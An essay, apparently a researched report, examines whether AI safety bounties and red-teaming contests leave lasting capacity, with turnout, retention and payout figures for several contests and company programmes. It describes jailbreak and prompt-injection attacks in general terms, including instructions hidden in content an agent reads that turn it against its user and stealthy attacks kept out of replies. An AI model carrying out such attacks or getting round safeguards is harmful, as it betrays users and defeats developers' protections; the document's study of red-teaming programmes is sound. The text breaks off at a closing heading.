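# Do bounties and prizes build lasting AI safety capacity, or only temporary activity?

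## What would count as lasting capacity?

Bounties and prizes pay for results instead of working hours. A bounty pays for each valid finding, such as a software flaw or a way past an AI model's safeguards, and may be ongoing or open for a limited time. A prize contest has a deadline, and winners are chosen by judges or by rank on a leaderboard. Software companies have long paid bounties for reports of security flaws, and governments and foundations have long offered prizes for inventions. AI companies, public agencies and donors now use both in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident or deliberate misuse.

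Bounties and prizes nearly always produce a burst of activity, but it is harder to know what remains when the payments stop. Lasting capacity here means people, organisations, tools and data that still contribute to safety work after the payments end and would not have done so without them. A researcher who continues for years but would have done so anyway does not count. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the payments.

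### Four ways of paying outsiders

A red-teaming bounty pays outsiders to attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty on biological risks into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single input that makes a model answer many questions its developer trained it to refuse. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme lets OpenAI learn about weaknesses in its safeguards before people with worse intentions find them.

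OpenAI (2026) had opened a broader public programme that March. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks but covers prompt injection, among other things. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads turn the agent against its user's wishes. An agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by browsing the web. To qualify, a prompt injection attack must work at least half the time. Company staff then triage incoming reports by sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate, and ranking the valid ones. The confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that prove to be real vulnerabilities. When it is low, the sponsor's staff spend much of their time on reports that reveal no real vulnerability.

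In a jailbreak contest, many people attack the same models at once. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for their developers, opened a contest in prompt injection in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants need no credentials, and the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The sponsors receive the attacks made on their own models, and governments may also receive results. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped analyse another Gray Swan contest and in return was to receive data on the attackers' strategies for use in its own security tests (CAISI, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*).

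*AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports more than 40 entries in two months for a prize for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend). The organisers had planned to give $5,000 but divided $15,000 among six winners. A donor to such a prize gets written work and some idea of who can produce it. Prizes can be inducement prizes, announced in advance for reaching a stated goal, or recognition prizes, which honour work already done. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) proposes some of each: money for a working prototype of a device that would restrict what a data centre's chips can do, and best-paper awards at conferences.

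In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran one in which subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chances of catastrophe this century from AI and other causes. Foundations and government agencies usually sponsor these tournaments. They receive the probabilities, the reasoning behind them and, once enough of the outcomes are known, a record of whose estimates have been accurate.

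### What can stay behind

The most obvious lasting capacity a scheme might leave is trained people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argued in a 2023 report that even if a safety bounty yields few findings that the company's own testers would have missed, it teaches outsiders to stress-test models, and some of them may later work for auditors or in red teams. Gray Swan has deliberately built part of this path. Kahn describes beginners' challenges between competitions, training certificates, and invitations for top performers to join real testing jobs. The existence of these routes doesn't show how many people take them.

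Tools and data can remain available after everyone who made them has lost interest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from prompt injections collected during a one-month contest. The benchmark is a fixed test that other researchers can run on later models, and it counts as lasting capacity if they do.

Organisations are a third kind of lasting capacity, and the hardest to credit to any one payment. Gray Swan has run its contest platform since September 2024, but it also sells testing to AI companies, so prize money is at most part of the reason it exists. A contest team that disbands after the awards would not count, even if the contest was good.

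Published knowledge needs no upkeep, though it becomes outdated. A bounty can even reduce how much is published. Rethink Priorities pointed out that if a company requires secrecy, the payment gives people who would have probed the model anyway a reason not to publish what they find. A non-disclosure agreement may be sensible where the subject is biological weapons, but it means that only the company gains the knowledge.

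*Persistence* (Frey and Rogers, 2014) describes four ways a change in behaviour can outlast the programme that caused it: people form habits, they come to think differently, future action takes less money or effort, or something outside the programme keeps rewarding them. Frey and Rogers were considering home energy use, but the list applies fairly well to contests. A contestant may now test every new model out of habit, be convinced that the flaws matter, have software from one attack that makes the next easier, or have an employer who pays for the skill. If a contest has none of these effects, there is little reason to expect much activity after the money ends.

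### Why temporary need not mean wasted

A scheme can be worth the money even if it leaves no lasting capacity, because a report of a flaw that internal testing missed is valuable in itself. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that some rare flaws will slip past even a careful company's testers, and that if such a company's model does cause harm, the cause will presumably be something they missed.

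As a rough, invented example, suppose an unknown flaw has a 2% chance of causing $5 million of damage over the coming year, and the company's own staff have a 50% chance of finding it in time. An outside report is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $50,000, to the company. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rates for ordinary security flaws in November 2026, and that a critical flaw in a core product now earns a base bounty of up to $30,000. If the company paid $30,000 for the report, it would come out ahead as long as triage and repair cost less than the remaining $20,000, even if the finder never looked at an AI system again.

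The calculation depends on the even chance. OpenAI's engineers also use the company's own models to search for vulnerabilities, and as that search improves, outside reports add less. The calculation also depends on the flaw being fixable, as software bugs usually are. Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties to do less for AI than bug bounties do for security because problems in a model are harder to repair quickly. The rules of OpenAI's public programme seem to reflect the same difficulty, since OpenAI will consider flaws outside the listed categories only if discrete steps would fix them. A report is worth less when the developer can only make an attack less likely to succeed, or must repeat the work for the next model. The case for the bounty then depends more on its other lasting benefits.

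### Measuring what remains

Three useful measures are retention, conversion and reuse. Retention is the share of active participants who are active again at a stated later date. An active participant is someone who made at least one attempt or entry, so registering alone doesn't count. Conversion is the number or share of participants who move into regular paid or sustained safety work. Reuse, for tools and data, is the number of later projects by other people that rely on them.

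Each of these measures is easy to inflate. Kahn's figure of about 15,000 for Gray Swan's community counts participants in a Discord chat channel, who may not have attacked a model. Retention while a sponsor is paying also doesn't show that people will stay after the payments stop. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI's new rates include a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at the higher tiers, and people who return for a bonus have not yet shown what they would do without it.

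The fourth measure looks at total activity instead of individuals. The lasting share is the part of the rise in activity that remains after payouts stop:

lasting share = (after − before) ÷ (during − before)

In an invented example, 20 people regularly test AI models for safety flaws before a bounty opens, 200 do while it pays, and 38 do a year after it closes. The number rose by 180 during the bounty and was still 18 above its starting level a year later, so the lasting share of the increase is 18 ÷ 180, or 10%. From the same figures, an organiser could truthfully say that the field nearly doubled, from 20 to 38, and a critic that activity fell by 81% after the money stopped.

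The three counts used to calculate the lasting share must use the same definition of activity and cover periods of equal length. The share can be negative. If only 14 people were active afterwards, it would be about −3%. This can happen through crowding out, in which introducing payment weakens a person's own motive for a task. A high share of a small rise may also matter less than a low share of a large one, since half of a rise of 10 is only 5 people. The 38 people active afterwards may not be the same people who were active during the bounty, so retention has to be reported alongside the lasting share.

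The weakest part of the formula is "before", which assumes that the earlier level would have continued without the bounty, even though AI safety has been a growing field. If the 20 would have grown anyway to 25 during the bounty period and 30 by the later count, the calculation becomes (38 − 30) ÷ (200 − 25), and the lasting share falls from 10% to just under 5%.

Education researchers avoid this problem by using control groups. They measure something close to the lasting share, called persistence, by dividing a programme's effect at follow-up by its effect when the programme ended. Both effects are measured against children who were not in the programme. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) pooled 87 randomised trials and estimated that 46% of the initial effect persisted after six to twelve months. No type of programme it examined kept its full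 effect, and the features that theorists had expected to matter explained little of the variation in persistence.

Even in these well-run trials, the estimated share of the effect that lasts depends on the method and on when the effect is measured. The average effect fell from 0.30 standard deviations (a unit based on the normal spread of scores) at the end of a programme to 0.21 at six to twelve months, which is 70% of the original effect. The 46% is lower because it comes from a regression that excludes the part of the later effect, about 0.06, that does not depend on the size of the first effect. At one to two years the average was 0.07, based on fewer results. Children's test scores are very different from red-teaming, so the 46% should not be used as a benchmark for a bounty. But a sponsor who counts participants a month after the last payout should expect a better result than one who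 waits two years.

### Selection and displacement

People commonly cite past winners' careers as evidence for prizes, but winners were often already on their way into the field. A commenter on OscarD's post recalls an essay competition whose organisers later hired the winning writer as an editor. The competition may have made that writer's career, brought it forward by a few months, or just been where the organisers happened to notice the writer. OscarD concedes that a prize will not necessarily have caused the work either.

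One remedy is to compare narrow winners with narrow losers. If a contest pays the ten best entries, the people in tenth and eleventh place are probably much alike, so a large gap within such pairs in later years, across many contests, is likely to come from the prize. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) makes this comparison for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where medals depend on exam score cut-offs. Among 4,710 participants from 1981 to 2000, each extra point on the 42-point exam was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a later mathematics doctorate. Participants just above a medal cut-off were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn one than those just below, with a standard error of 2.5, so the medal's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 6. Ability, as measured by the exam, therefore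 predicts a later doctorate, but the study finds no detectable additional effect from the medal and can't rule out a modest one.

A researcher who uses this method on AI contests must follow everyone who narrowly won or lost, including losers who never enter another contest, because the losers who do come back are likely to be the keenest. The comparison measures the effect of winning but not the effect of holding the contest, since the narrow losers took part too.

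A sponsor with more suitable applicants than places could measure this by drawing lots and later comparing everyone offered a place with everyone turned away. The comparison has to include people who were offered a place but did nothing with it. In a randomised trial of advanced olympiad training by Gaule and co-authors (2026), roughly half of the students given a place barely took part, while the estimated gain for those who engaged fully was large, at 0.66 standard deviations. Comparing only the engaged students with the control group would have reintroduced selection bias. OpenAI's biology bounty asks applicants about their experience, which is nearly the opposite of choosing them by lottery. If its participants later take safety jobs, many may have been heading there already.

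Displacement is a problem even when a bounty changes what people do. OscarD warns that a prize may draw people to its topic when they would otherwise have done more important work elsewhere. Public economists routinely deal with the same problem. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), a manual for judging public spending, uses the example of a state loan that keeps a business running. The benefit is the goods the business produces, and the cost is the loss of what its workers and premises might otherwise have produced for other firms, perhaps more productively. Officials are therefore expected to look beyond the group a scheme is aimed at.

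In the invented example, suppose that 12 of the 18 extra people still testing models a year later had left other safety research to do it. The field as a whole would then have gained only 6 people. Detecting this requires a count across the whole field, including topics without prizes, before, during and after the contest, because a count within the bounty programme would miss the losses elsewhere. If work on neighbouring topics dips when the contest opens, while similar topics further away hold steady, the contest has probably drawn people away from the neighbouring topics. Asking entrants how they would otherwise have spent the time is easier but less reliable, since most people are poor judges of what they would have done.

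## Who enters AI red-teaming contests, and how many come back?

Gray Swan has held 19 public contests since September 2024 and paid contestants more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's tests. The turnout figures don't separate newcomers from people who had entered before, so most of the evidence on retention is indirect.

### Turnout and prize money

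Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants in its first contest, which opened in September 2024 and offered $40,000 in prizes for jailbreaking any of 25 models. Zou and colleagues counted almost 2,000 in the contest of March and April 2025, which offered $171,800. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants in a three-week contest in late 2025, which again offered $40,000.

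| Contest | Prize money | Participants | Prize money per participant | Attempts per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | $63 | about 160 |
| March–April 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | $86 | about 900 |
| Late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | $86 | about 585 |

Turnout rose and fell with the prize money. From the first contest to the second, the prize pool grew 4.3 times and turnout about 3.2 times. From the second to the third, both fell by 77%. People who enter mainly for money would behave roughly this way, with more joining as the prize pool grows until the average winnings are no longer worth their time.

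Three contests can't establish that, because much else changed between them. The spring contest lasted four weeks and accepted both attacks typed directly into the chat and instructions hidden in other material. The late-2025 contest was shorter, accepted only hidden instructions, and usually required attackers to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's reply to its user. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes significantly more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. A harder contest would probably have drawn fewer people whatever the prize. Sponsors may also put up more money for contests they already expect to be popular.

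The average is also a poor guide to what a typical entrant could expect to earn. The spring contest paid people for having the most, the fastest or the first successes, so many entrants presumably won nothing.

The first and third contests are the fairest to compare because they offered the same total prize money. Turnout was 26% lower in the third. Its harder task could explain the entire drop, but the figures are hard to read as a sign that a committed community was forming.

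A contest outside the series is also evidence against a simple rule that larger prizes attract more participants. In December 2024 Microsoft opened LLMail-Inject, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant for $10,000 in prizes, a quarter of Gray Swan's first prize pool. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* reports 621 registered participants (about $16 in prize money each), almost as many as Gray Swan had. Some of the 621 may have registered without competing, so the gap in cost per active participant could be smaller than the gap per registrant.

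According to the Gray Swan figures, at most about 23% of the spring entrants competed again in late 2025, when there were 464 participants. The share is lower if any of those 464 were new. Entrants who skipped the later contest hadn't necessarily given up red-teaming, because some may have entered other contests.

The prompt-injection contest itself has come back. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection AI published about its first open-weight model, describes it as a recurring competition and lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The report gives no turnout for these rounds. Kahn, who wrote about the $300,000 challenge on the day it opened, gives no turnout for that contest either.

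Gray Swan's tracker shows 4,508 red-teamers, 1,179 of whom succeeded at least once. These unlabeled numbers appear beside the company's newest contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. If they cover that contest alone, turnout was more than double that of spring 2025, and the average entrant sent more than 1,200 messages in twelve days. But the tracker also lists 26 tested models, and the November contest had 24, so the figures may well cover more than one event. They are too uncertain to add to the table.

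### Members, entrants and a small core

Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page for potential buyers of its testing, claims a community of more than 23,000 people. The 464 entrants of late 2025 would be 2% of that number, and the 4,508 red-teamers on the tracker, over whatever period they competed, would be about a fifth.

Fredrikson told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to red-team the leading models has shrunk, a less cheerful account than the sales page gives. He said membership of the company's chat channel has held up, but only after a lot of work to keep people engaged, and that without this work "it definitely would be shrinking". Fredrikson has an incentive to make the community sound healthy, so his admission deserves more weight than the headline number. It suggests that keeping people involved requires continued spending on staff time, if not on prizes.

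A September 2025 contest shows how far registrations can overstate activity. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, set 11 tasks over ten days. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that of the 504 people who registered, 217 (43%) solved at least one task and 72 (14%) solved all 11. The paper counts only those 217 as "active", so it groups people who tried and failed with people who never logged in.

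Most players who got started kept going. The median active player solved ten tasks, and half solved their first within about 20 minutes of opening one. All 124 players who solved at least ten tasks attempted the hardest one, compared with about half of the other 93. Bozdemir and colleagues call this strong retention, meaning that people stayed until the end of a ten-day event. Their data come from the event's logs, which don't cover who was still attacking models a month later. Many players may have solved their first task quickly because they already had the skill, or just because the opening task was easy, since 98% of active players solved it.

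People also drop out of contests that offer no cash. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a contest to find harmful flaws in image generators. The organisers offered places on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 (41%) submitted anything. The organisers aimed their publicity at academics because these rewards would suit them. The type of reward may therefore affect who enters as well as how many.

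In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, the 50 most active of the 464 entrants made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. Those 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, and the others about 80. Dziemian and colleagues also identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with little change. In four of the five, a single person had contributed every example.

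A simple retention rate can therefore mislead a sponsor in either direction. If all 414 of the less active entrants left and the 50 most active stayed, retention would be only 11%, but the next contest could still produce most of the previous one's findings. If the 50 left and everyone else stayed, retention would be 89%, but most of the work would disappear. Attracting a large crowd still has some value, because organisers can't know in advance who will be good at red-teaming. But anyone measuring lasting capacity should report retention among the most active entrants separately and check whether they are the same people each time.

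### Looking for returners elsewhere

Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject contest in two phases, so it is a better place than most to look for returning contestants. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports 370,724 submissions in the eight-week first phase. The second phase opened in March 2025, more than five weeks after the first closed, and ran for five weeks. It offered $6,000 in prizes and drew 90,916 submissions. The daily rate fell from about 6,500 submissions to about 2,500.

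The drop may partly reflect changes to the contest rather than lost interest. The second phase had 24 levels instead of 40, and the daily rate per level fell less, by about 35%. The organisers had also strengthened the defences and blocked successful attacks from the first phase, including reworded versions. Returning contestants therefore couldn't just resubmit their old work, and some may have decided that a smaller prize didn't justify starting over.

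The second phase, held a few months later with a smaller purse, still attracted 218 new participants. Abdelnabi and colleagues add them to the original 621 for a total of 839. Because that total counts each person once, it doesn't show how many of the 621 came back.

Microsoft and its collaborators published every submission to the contest with its phase, the time and an anonymous team identifier. If the identifiers stayed the same across the two phases, anyone could count the teams that appear in both and check whether the strongest teams were more likely to return. That would measure retention, but only for a second paid contest.

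HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest with ten challenges, was larger. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts. Because these figures cover a single event, they measure how many people a contest can reach but not how many stay.

A group called the AI Village has organised a series of Generative Red Team challenges at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, the third of them in 2025. Three editions show some persistence among the organisers and hosts, but the contestants could have been almost entirely different people each time. This is especially hard to judge at a convention, because many people who try a challenge there came for other reasons.

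### Practice without a purse

Since June 2025 Gray Swan has also run the Proving Ground, a series of practice challenges with four new tasks every Wednesday. It is closer to a test of what people do without prize money. Participants earn points for each success, recognition for speed and for taking part week after week, and a place on a leaderboard. Their results go on a public profile that they can show to employers. The company presents the series as training for its cash contests and a way to get hired.

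Gray Swan's launch notice and its description of the scheme don't say how many people take part. If thousands kept coming every week for points alone, that would be good evidence that the habit can outlast the cash. The first contest could have supplied a similar test, because the company left its format open to play after the prizes had gone and invited people to continue, but this would require a later count of how many did.

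Even good weekly figures would need careful interpretation, because people who practise for the next $300,000 contest are still responding to prize money, although nobody pays them that week. The public profile is a similar incentive if they hope it will lead to a job. Both are what Frey and Rogers called outside rewards, and both could disappear if AI companies stopped sponsoring contests or buying human testing. The weekly scheme also depends on Gray Swan to write the tasks, run the models and judge the results. If it stopped, contestants would lose the place where they practise as well as the points.

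The timing of activity could help to separate these motives. If participation climbed in the weeks before each cash contest and collapsed afterwards, most people would be training for the money. Steady participation through a long gap, especially by people who had never won, would point to interest or habit. The most informative group would be people who used to enter cash contests, stopped, and still took part on Wednesdays.

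### Contestants and careers

Accounts of who the contestants are differ. Gray Swan described its first entrants as hackers and bug bounty hunters. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers* calls the community security professionals, while Kahn writes of citizen red-teamers such as the Melbourne lawyer. Both kinds of people plainly take part, but the named individuals are too few to establish the proportions. The organisers of the image-generator contest didn't collect demographic information directly from contestants.

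Two of the top four teams in LLMail-Inject came from the security company Trend Micro and already had relevant experience. One was a group of five, who told Microsoft that their earlier work on detecting prompt injection had given them a significant advantage. The other was a single employee whose job already involved training language models. The contest didn't have to recruit these people into AI security, but it may have deepened their expertise, and the group of five expected what they had learned to benefit their future work. Another top-four finisher approached the contest as a puzzle and said it was friendly to beginners.

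Forbes describes one returning contestant, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment who began jailbreaking models for fun. Over almost a year, Bettridge entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform, earned $10,000 (less than $10 per challenge), and came to believe that testing models was important. That belief might keep someone going after the prizes end, but the case only shows Bettridge returning while prizes were still on offer. Bettridge also still worked at Blizzard rather than in AI safety. Journalists tend to write about the people who stayed, so the case can't indicate how common it is for contestants to keep returning.

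When it announced the Proving Ground, Gray Swan (2025) said it had hired more than ten contractors directly from its contests, along with "multiple" full-time employees and some interns. By then it had paid contestants more than $370,000. The hiring claim is more credible than a vague promise of career opportunities because the company knows whom it has hired, but Gray Swan gave no names or exact total and didn't say how long anyone stayed.

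The spring contest alone had drawn at least about 2,000 people by that date. Ten contractors would be about 0.5% of them. Even if contractors, employees and interns totaled 20, which is a generous guess, they would be no more than 1%. But 20 hires would be a large number relative to the core of about 50 very active people. A contest may therefore be a fairly good way to find the few people worth employing, even if it is an inefficient way to train large numbers of people.

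Some of the people hired probably don't owe their new work to the contest, since they may have been professional testers who would soon have found similar contracts. Others may have had the skill but no way to prove it, like the lawyer whose legal career would have given an AI company no evidence of a talent for jailbreaking. Hiring people like the lawyer could count as lasting capacity even if the contest taught them nothing. Gray Swan could learn a lot by asking its recruits what they did before they entered and tracking them after their first contract. It could also track strong contestants it didn't hire, since some may have found safety work elsewhere and would be missing from the company's own count.

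## What do AI companies' own bounties leave behind?

An AI company that runs its own bounty sees everything outsiders try against its models and decides how much of it to share. Since 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have turned short trial bounties into programmes with no closing date. Testers can now keep taking part, but the companies keep most of the testers' findings private.

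### From short trials to standing programmes

OpenAI opened a bounty for ordinary security flaws in April 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI asked people to submit safety problems in its models through a separate form. Anthropic was already paying invited researchers for safety flaws in its released models when it announced a second bounty in August 2024. The new bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, according to the company's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.

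The safeguards were filters that check both what a user types and what the model writes. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples that a model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the test of a prototype, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody won the full $15,000 reward, which required finding one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. If someone had, the reward would have been about $5 for each hour the whole group spent.

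In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone attack it. It counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The number who passed the first of the eight questions was also 339, so the count probably leaves out anyone who tried it and failed. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours.

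The demonstration opened on 3 February with no prize, and Anthropic announced rewards of $10,000 and $20,000 two days later. A daily count of active participants would show how much the money increased participation, although publicity would make the comparison less reliable. Anthropic's totals combine the paid and unpaid days, so they don't show this.

Anthropic brought back researchers from its August 2024 bounty for another round in May 2025. The new round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), offered up to $25,000, and when it ended, its participants moved straight into a new programme for the next model, Claude Opus 4. This is the clearest sign of retention from any company scheme, but the announcement doesn't give the number of researchers who returned, and the reward was higher than in the earlier round.

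OpenAI took a similar path. It ran occasional private campaigns on biological risks, then opened one for its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026 and made the programme permanent in July. People who had applied to the GPT-5.5 round didn't have to apply again.

| Jailbreak bounty | Who could take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 2024 | Invited researchers | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 |
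| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited researchers | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, by June 2026 | Accepted applicants and invited researchers | $35,000 |
| OpenAI biology, from April 2026 | Vetted researchers | $25,000 |
| OpenAI biology, from July 2026 | Vetted researchers | $50,000 |

A standing programme makes it easier to keep skilled testers, because they don't leave between rounds. It also makes lasting capacity harder to measure, because measuring how much lasts requires a period after payments stop.

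Google has concentrated on flaws that resemble conventional security problems. It extended its bounties to generative AI in 2023 and for a time handled reports of AI flaws within its product-abuse programme, which offered rewards between $100 and $13,337 (Google, *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*). In October 2025 it opened a separate AI programme that offered up to $30,000 for a single report; by then, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for reporting flaws in Google's AI systems (Miliani, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*).

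That is far more than OpenAI's public safety programme is known to have paid. Google pays for attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions, leak a user's private data or reveal the model's parameters. It doesn't pay for getting a model to produce forbidden content, because it considers a bounty the wrong format for such problems, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Any skill the programme builds is therefore mostly in securing AI products.

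### How the rules shape what remains

Anthropic and OpenAI both vet the people who test their defences against biological misuse. This keeps the number of reports manageable, and Anthropic said it was staying invite-only so that it could give prompt feedback. But vetting also means the programmes mainly admit people who already have the skill. The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original platform might have struggled to get in. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes a trial environment with nothing confidential in it, where newcomers could show what they can do before signing anything.

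The barrier in OpenAI's public programme is the rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten falls well short, but if an attacker planted it on a web page that 1,000 AI agents read, it would still hijack about 100 of them. The programme may accept a less reliable attack if its impact is high and the researcher can prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

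A success-rate threshold helps staff tell whether a repair has worked. If an attack used to succeed half the time and the repair did nothing, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. For an attack that used to succeed one time in ten, staff would need 33 failures in a row to be equally confident. But a company can easily automate 33 attempts, so this is a reason to have some threshold but only a weak reason to set it at 50%.

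OpenAI's programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine, and it would be hard to justify paying much for either. The exclusion also covers more serious jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns. Someone who discovers a dangerous one without having joined a campaign cannot claim a public bounty from OpenAI.

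### Six rewarded findings

In June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticised OpenAI's public programme for rewarding only six findings. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. A few days after the March launch, the news site DIGIT had counted two rewarded findings with an average payout of $500. If the other four each earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid outsiders about $2,000 in total.

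OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 findings by the time the safety bounty launched publicly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The totals exaggerate the difference between the programmes because the security programme started three years earlier. It had averaged about 12 rewarded findings a month, compared with two or three for the safety programme since its public launch. If the safety programme is instead dated from July 2025, as in the June post, its rate falls to about one every two months.

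The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Knowing how many reports OpenAI received would help to separate these explanations. If hundreds of people had submitted reports and OpenAI had paid for six, the problem would be the rules or the quality of the reports, whereas if only 20 people had, the programme would mainly need more participants. The post also criticises OpenAI for not explaining which reports it accepts and why, which leaves researchers unable to learn from one another's rejections.

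At these rates the public programme is unlikely to support anyone's career. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty, more than quadrupling the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws on average. Pogorelec reports that an exceptional finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, and that OpenAI will set aside extra money for people who test newly launched features. A researcher who can do both kinds of work has good reason to choose conventional security. The biology bounty also pays well, but its participants have to keep their work secret.

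### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The case for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that could help someone build biological weapons. Publishing a universal jailbreak before the company blocks it would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A private report gives the company time to block it.

Filters have made quick repairs more plausible than they were when Rethink Priorities doubted that companies could fix model problems quickly. A company can add a new type of attack to a filter's training examples without retraining the model itself. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to the two models in July 2026 with a new filter that blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls. It may not have been discovered through a bounty,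 but private reports make this kind of repair possible.

Once a company has fixed a weakness, there is less reason to keep it secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and its summary of the terms gives no end date. A researcher who beat the safeguards would have the money but couldn't show a future employer how they did it, or warn other companies whose models might have the same weakness.

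Companies can also publish details of a test while keeping the attacks secret. After its February 2025 demonstration, Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent, the broad types of attack that worked and the errors its automated grader had made. It also named the winners, who could then show the page to employers. Publishing the number of participants and their hours made the result much easier to interpret, because a report that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little unless readers know how many people looked and for how long.

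### Protection for people outside the programmes

A bounty also permits participants to do things that a company's terms of service usually forbid. This matters for lasting capacity because someone who learns to test models in a bounty may lose that permission when the bounty ends. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing suspended accounts can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

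Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who research its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix the flaws before the details could be made public.

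The proposal would also give companies less control over which researchers get access. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who deserved it, and would be responsible for any misuse by the people they approved. Longpre and colleagues worried that companies favoured researchers they already knew. They based this on informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledged that their sample left out people whom the legal risk had kept from doing the research at all. The evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how much research it prevents.

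A company can promise not to sue a researcher, but it can't protect them from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images for any purpose. Companies also worry, with reason, that people with bad intentions will call themselves researchers. The proposed answer is to judge people by what they did, so that anyone who broke the reporting rules would lose the protection.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. The later bounties also partly achieve what Longpre and colleagues proposed, since companies now pay some people for jailbreaks that their terms had prohibited. But those companies still choose who takes part, and OpenAI's biology programme has confidentiality terms instead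 of the proposal's 90-day delay. Former participants who want to continue without permission can use models they download and run themselves, which don't require an account that a company can suspend. Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason so much independent testing had focused on Meta's Llama models.

### Who keeps the capacity

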